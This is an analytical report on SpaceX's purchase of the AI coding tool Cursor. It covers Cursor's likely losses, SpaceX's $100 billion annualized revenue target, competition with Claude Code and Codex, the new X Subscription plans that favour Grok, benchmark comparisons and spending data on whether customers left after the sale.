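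SpaceX may never have to report a goodwill impairment on Cursor, because it has merged Cursor's staff and products into the AI division. If it tests the division as one business, the value of the computer rentals can offset a decline at Cursor. For example, if the division had a book value of $150 billion and were worth $600 billion, Cursor could become worthless without causing an impairment. The absence of an impairment would therefore be weak evidence that SpaceX paid a sensible price.

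### Whether Cursor made a profit

The AI division's operating profit of $431 million doesn't show how much Cursor earned or lost. A rough estimate suggests Cursor lost money. At a gross margin of 5%, in line with the slightly positive margin it had reached by April, $608 million of revenue would leave about $30 million to pay for salaries, marketing and research.

Employee awards probably cost far more than that. If SpaceX spreads the $23.4 billion evenly over four years, the expense is nearly $5.9 billion a year, more than Cursor's annual revenue at its recent pace, and about $770 million for the first 48 days. The actual expense depends on when the awards vest, but even half of the $770 million would have turned a small gross profit into a large loss.

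Cursor's costs also depend on whose models its customers use. When customers switch from Claude to Grok, SpaceX pays for its own computers and electricity instead of paying Anthropic. Much of that cost appears as depreciation, which spreads a computer's price over its working life.

Switching from Claude to Grok could make Cursor look better on one of SpaceX's published profit measures, adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), even if the total cost of serving customers stayed the same. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation on the computers that run Grok and amortization of Cursor's technology. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, reported adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion for the third quarter, compared with an operating profit of $2.8 billion.

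### The October call and the $100 billion target

On the October 20 earnings call, SpaceX's management said growth came mainly from the AI division's computing business and Starlink, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026). Cursor provided about 4% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. Revenue grew 161% from a year earlier, and would have grown about 150% without Cursor.

The AI division would have overtaken Starlink in revenue even without Cursor, though *Fortune* listed Cursor among the reasons. Excluding Cursor, the division took in about $6.95 billion, compared with $5.25 billion for the connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink.

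Cursor's revenue also makes up a small part of Musk's best-known financial target for 2026. On the August 4 earnings call, he said SpaceX was on course for $100 billion in annualized revenue by December, including Cursor (Fortune, 2026). Dolphin Research's *SpaceX (Trans)* (2026) explained that management would calculate this by multiplying December's revenue by 12. SpaceX would therefore need about $8.3 billion in revenue that month.

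It could do so and still report far less than $100 billion for 2026. In August, analysts expected about $45.9 billion for the whole year, according to Patra and Kapadia.

SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58.3 billion a year. The table adds the effect of owning Cursor for a full quarter and the $6.7 billion of new cloud contracts that SpaceX had signed by early August. Those contracts cover six months and began to ramp up in October.

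| Source | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | $58.3 billion |
| Cursor for the full quarter instead of 48 days | $2.2 billion |
| New cloud contracts, at their average rate | $13.4 billion |
| Growth still needed | $26.1 billion |
| Target | $100 billion |

The gap is large but not impossible to close, because SpaceX's revenue was growing quickly and was probably higher in September than the quarterly average. Cursor can't contribute much, since even its own forecast of $6 billion is only 6% of the target. SpaceX needs far more from computer rentals, and Patra and Kapadia reported that management expected cloud services to contribute the most to near-term growth.

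In its third-quarter filing, SpaceX listed its annualized revenue target among the forecasts that might not come true. Musk's longer-term goal is much larger. Dolphin Research reported that management now aimed for $1 trillion in actual annual revenue in 2030, a year earlier than planned before its stock market listing. At its recent pace, Cursor would contribute less than 0.5% of that.

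## Competition with Claude Code and Codex

When SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor in April 2026, few businesses used Grok, and Anthropic and OpenAI already sold the coding agents that competed most directly with Cursor. By October, more businesses were paying SpaceX's AI division, but Anthropic still had about seven times as many in the same data. Spending records don't show customers leaving Cursor in large numbers after the sale, but the most detailed records end in August and seem to leave out Claude Code and Codex.

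### Where Grok stood before the deal

By June, Musk had admitted that his AI business was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. The newspaper also reported, citing Bloomberg, that SpaceX had spent months hiring engineers away from Cursor. Owning Cursor didn't close the gap at once; in August, the headline of The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* included the words "Grok Is Falling Behind".

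新智元 put Grok's adoption among businesses at 7% in March 2026 without naming a source. The figure probably comes from ETR, a research firm that surveys corporate technology buyers. SaaStr, a publication for software companies, reported that ETR's March results had OpenAI at 56%, Claude at 48% and Google's Gemini at 40%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many companies use several models.

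Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, found nearly the same figure in its customers' purchasing records. In November 2025, 8% of the organizations with a generative AI supplier used xAI. Neither figure is specific to coding.

The ETR survey also helps explain why SpaceX wanted a coding tool. Claude's adoption rose from 21% to 48% in a year, and ETR attributed much of the increase to coding assistants. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from 41 percentage points to 8.

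### The three products in late 2026

Claude Code and Codex are built around their makers' own models, while Grok Build also offers models from competitors. The last row of the table comes from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which is based on Ramp's payment records. The row counts businesses that paid each company for any AI product, so many may not use its coding tool.

| | Grok Build | Claude Code | Codex |
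|---|---|---|---|
| Company | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Models | Grok, Composer, and models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others | Claude | OpenAI's models |
| Usual way to pay | X Subscription, with outside models charged by the token | Claude subscription, or by the token | ChatGPT subscription, or by the token |
| Businesses paying the company, October 2026 | 6.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

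The published user counts are hard to compare. Cursor had more than 1 million daily active users in the spring, according to PitchBook (2026), and 新智元 reported more than 1 million paying users. The estimate of over 4 million active developers presumably includes people who use Cursor less often or for free. 新智元 also reported that the command-line version of Codex passed 1 million developers within a month of launch, but some of them may have tried it once and stopped.

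Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, estimated the market for AI coding products at $34 billion. Revenue from the AI labs' coding agents had grown from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while revenue in the rest of the market had grown 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The labs' share therefore rose from less than a quarter to about 71%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits when the labs look strong, but even a much smaller increase would have changed the market.

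Cursor's sales in August and September were running at about $4.6 billion a year, or about 14% of Menlo's total. Its share of business spending was probably lower, because the $4.6 billion includes subscriptions that individual developers bought for themselves.

### The advantage of owning the model

Anthropic pays for the computing when a developer uses Claude in Claude Code, but for the same use in Cursor, Cursor pays Anthropic's price, which also has to cover the cost of developing Claude and leave Anthropic a profit.

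Suppose fixing the online shop's discount codes costs Anthropic $1 in computing, and Anthropic charges Cursor $2.50 for it. A developer on a $30 monthly plan gives the agent 20 jobs of this size. In Claude Code, those jobs cost Anthropic $20, leaving $10 of the subscription. If Cursor included the same jobs in a $30 plan, it would pay Anthropic $50 and lose $20. To break even, Cursor would have to raise its price, limit use or negotiate a large discount.

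A company with its own model avoids the supplier's markup but has to pay to develop the model. If development costs $3 billion and the company saves $1.50 on each job, it needs 2 billion jobs to recover the money. A large lab can spread the cost over chatbots, coding agents and sales to other companies. SpaceX can do the same with Grok, while Cursor had only one main product as an independent company.

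The saving also depends on developers choosing the company's model over rivals such as Claude. Even then, a cheap model that needs several attempts can cost SpaceX more than an expensive one that succeeds on the first try.

Lower prices help companies that buy models from others. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, though some of that decline may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. If Anthropic cut the $2.50 price in the example by 21% while its computing cost stayed at $1, Cursor's extra cost per job would fall from $1.50 to about $1.

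IDC expected OpenAI's August notice to push companies toward tools built around their own models, and thought it gave SpaceX a stronger reason to combine Cursor's harness with Grok. SpaceX made Grok 4.5 the default model in its original terminal tool in July, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. That tool did not run on Cursor's harness until the November renaming.

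SpaceX has also priced Grok to attract developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to tbreak, while Grok 4.6 cost less than half as much at launch.

### How the October plans favor Grok

On October 12, SpaceX replaced Cursor's paid plans for new customers with plans sold as the X Subscription, which include only Grok and Composer. Most of the old paid plans included a monthly allowance for other companies' models. New customers who want Claude or Gemini need at least the Premium plan and pay the supplier's list price from the first request.

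Cornelißen (2026), in *Cursor wird Grok Build*, matched the old plans with the closest new ones. Prices are per month, and the team prices are per person:

| Old Cursor plan | Old price | Closest new plan | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | Premium | $30 |
| Pro+ | $60 | Super | $100 |
| Ultra | $200 | Ultra | $200 |
| Teams Standard | $40 | Teams, Premium seat | $30 |
| Teams Premium | $120 | Teams, Super seat | $100 |

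Most individuals pay more under the new plans, while teams pay less, not counting any use of outside models. SpaceX promises at least twice as much coding with Grok and Composer as the comparable old plan allowed. This allowance also covers the Grok apps and Grok Bot, so a busy week of office work could leave less for programming.

Individuals can also buy an $8 Plus plan, but it doesn't offer outside models, even through a customer's own API key. According to xAI's *Pricing*, Premium allows 4 times as much use as Plus, Super 15 times and Ultra 50 times. Ultra costs 25 times as much as Plus, so each unit of use costs half as much. Heavy users on flat plans were expensive for Cursor when it paid Anthropic for their requests. SpaceX can afford larger allowances when these users choose Grok, which runs on SpaceX's own computers.

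The difference matters most to developers who prefer Claude. In Cursor's November test, the average task with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.85, so twenty such tasks would add $57 to a $30 Premium subscription. The same tasks with Grok would cost nothing extra if they fit within the weekly allowance.

This change is the clearest evidence so far that SpaceX favors its own models in Cursor. Developers can still choose Claude, but new customers have a financial reason not to. The change also protects SpaceX from losing money on flat plans, so it would have made some business sense even for an independent Cursor with its own Composer models.

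Teams and companies pay a further $0.25 per million tokens for many outside models. Cornelißen calculates that a team using 400 million tokens a month would pay an extra $100. The charge applies even to text that a model has recently processed and can reuse cheaply, which makes up much of an agent's work. If an outside model cost $0.50 per million tokens for this text, as Grok 4.6 did, the surcharge would raise the price by 50%. Customers pay it even when they use their own API key.

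The surcharge existed before SpaceX completed the purchase. On August 12, two days before the deal closed, Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded that Grok 4.6 would join Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5 on the list of exempt models.

Existing customers can keep their old plans and prices, but those who move to the X Subscription can't go back. Cornelißen advised teams to check which models they use before deciding. So far the new terms mostly affect people who started paying after October 12, and long-standing Claude users have a reason to keep their old plans.

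### Grok's coding ability beside its rivals

Cursor's own CursorBench 4.1 is the most useful recent comparison of Grok 4.7 with Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2. Grok scored 46.0% in November and Fable scored 56.5%. The ranking did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Codex.

If the score is treated as the share of tasks a model solved, dividing the average cost of a task by the score gives a rough cost per solved task. That cost is about $15 for Grok 4.7, $19 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's strongest model) and less than $6 for Claude Opus 5.5.

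SpaceX owns the company that runs CursorBench, so the benchmark is not independent, and any bias would probably favor Grok. On DeepSWE v1.1, an outside test from Datacurve, Grok 4.6 scored about 12 points higher than Grok 4.5. According to tbreak, VentureBeat concluded that Grok 4.6's launch results were clearer evidence of a substantial improvement over Grok 4.5 than of a general lead over competitors.

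The software around a model can also change its score. Kimi K2.5 scored nearly 8 points higher on a public coding test in Moonshot's setup than in Cursor's. CursorBench measures how well models work inside Cursor, but a developer who uses Claude Code runs Claude in Anthropic's software, where it might do better or worse. CursorBench scores therefore don't show which product is best.

### Cursor was losing market share before the sale

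Cursor was growing quickly while losing ground. It was the fastest-growing software vendor of 2025 among customers of Brex, another corporate card company, according to Fortune (2025). Brex based this ranking on card and bill payments by more than 35,000 customers.

Tech Jacks Solutions estimated from Ramp data that Cursor's share of spending on AI coding tools fell from about 41% to 26% in the 12 months after Claude Code's launch. Cursor's sales would still have grown, because the market grew to far more than the roughly 1.6 times its earlier size needed to offset the lost share.

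Cursor was independent in that period, with no parent company that had a competing model, and it let developers choose among the leading models. Many still moved their spending to a tool that mainly offered Claude, so although customers valued a choice of models, it wasn't enough to protect Cursor's share.

### Whether the new owner drove customers away

Critics of the purchase expected Cursor to lose customers who had valued its independence. On the day SpaceX announced the deal, Gartner told software engineering leaders in *SpaceX’s Cursor Acquisition Gives Its Enterprise AI Ambitions a Launch Vehicle* (2026) that the deal would give Cursor more capital and computing power but also raise questions about model choice and who controlled the product's direction. 新智元 thought the purchase made Cursor less likely to ever catch up with Claude Code.

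If many customers had objected to SpaceX, some should have left between the April option and the August closing. Ramp tracks the share of organizations using Cursor among those that buy from at least one company in its AI coding tools category:

| Size of organization | January 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 93% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Medium | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
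| Small | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Cursor's share among large companies, which have the most elaborate rules about suppliers, rose by 4 points between April and August. These figures show no sign that the announcement drove customers away.

But they could miss a large loss to Claude Code or Codex. The category seems to exclude both, presumably because companies buy them from Anthropic and OpenAI along with other AI products. Suppose 100 companies buy tools in the category and 95 of them use Cursor. If 20 of those drop Cursor and use only Claude Code, they leave the category. Cursor's share then falls only from 95% to 94% (75 of the remaining 80 companies), even though it has lost more than a fifth of its customers.

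Ramp also publishes a "competitor switch rate" for Cursor, which rose from 20% in August 2025 to 42% a year later. The term could refer to customers who came from competitors or to those who left for them. If it measures departures, most of the increase in departures came before the deal, since the rate rose 17 points in the eight months to April and 5 in the next four.

Cursor's revenue growth seems to have slowed over the summer, but at least part of the slowdown probably had nothing to do with the sale to SpaceX, because demand was weaker elsewhere too. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that spending by the heaviest AI spenders among Ramp's more than 85,000 US businesses peaked in July, and that Anthropic, which had no new owner, also saw its growth in dollars stall in the third quarter.

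The available data don't support the claim that the sale drove customers away, but they cover too little time to rule it out. A company that signed a one-year contract in May 2026 may not reconsider it until May 2027. Ramp's monthly figures for Cursor also stop before the October price change and the November renaming, either of which could give customers a stronger reason to leave than the change of ownership did.

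### Whether Cursor brings Grok into businesses

Supporters of the deal thought SpaceX could use Cursor to reach companies that had avoided Grok. Harrison Rolfes, a PitchBook analyst, said owning a tool that developers already trust was "a faster path to enterprise AI revenue than winning the model race". Gil Luria of the investment bank DA Davidson said Grok needed a coding product that companies could use alongside Claude Code and Codex. The Miami Herald quoted both from interviews with The Guardian.

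Kharazian's October figures appear to strongly support this view. The share of businesses paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's was flat, so SpaceX did not visibly take customers from either company. Kharazian called the division the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and predicted a "3-way race" that would push down prices.

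The index counts a business if it paid anything for a company's AI products during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It covers Ramp's own customers, who may not be typical of American companies. In a sample of 85,000 businesses, 6.3% is about 5,400.

The increase calls for some caution because SpaceX introduced the X Subscription that month, selling it through a company called X Subscription Corp. Kharazian did not say whether payments for Cursor count as payments to SpaceX's AI division. If they began to count when new customers bought the combined subscription, part of the increase reflects only a change in who collected the money. A business that paid $8 mainly for a checkmark on X might also count.

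The jump looks even more sudden next to Ramp's earlier figure. About 56% of businesses in the index paid for AI in September, so SpaceX's 4.1% of businesses was roughly 7% of AI buyers, close to xAI's 8% in November 2025. That share rose to about 11% in October. The two datasets differ, but they suggest that Grok's standing with businesses had hardly changed in the ten months before the new subscription, including the first six weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor.

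SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on September 21 and was promoting Grok Bot to Cursor's customers, which could also explain the October increase. To test whether Cursor led customers to buy Grok, Ramp could count how many companies that were paying for Cursor but not Grok in June later bought Grok or Grok Bot. Usage records would be better evidence, since a company can pay SpaceX for Cursor and run only Claude in it.

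Anthropic's rise shows that a coding tool can win business customers quickly, but it isn't a perfect precedent for Rolfes's argument, because Anthropic had a leading model as well as a popular tool. SpaceX has bought a popular tool, but its model still scores below several others that customers can select in the same app.

SpaceX needs large customers as well as more customers. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies in Ramp's data. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median business overall. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so Cursor gives SpaceX access to the right buyers. SpaceX's revenue will depend much more on whether those buyers choose Grok for their most expensive work than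 on thousands of new $30 subscriptions.
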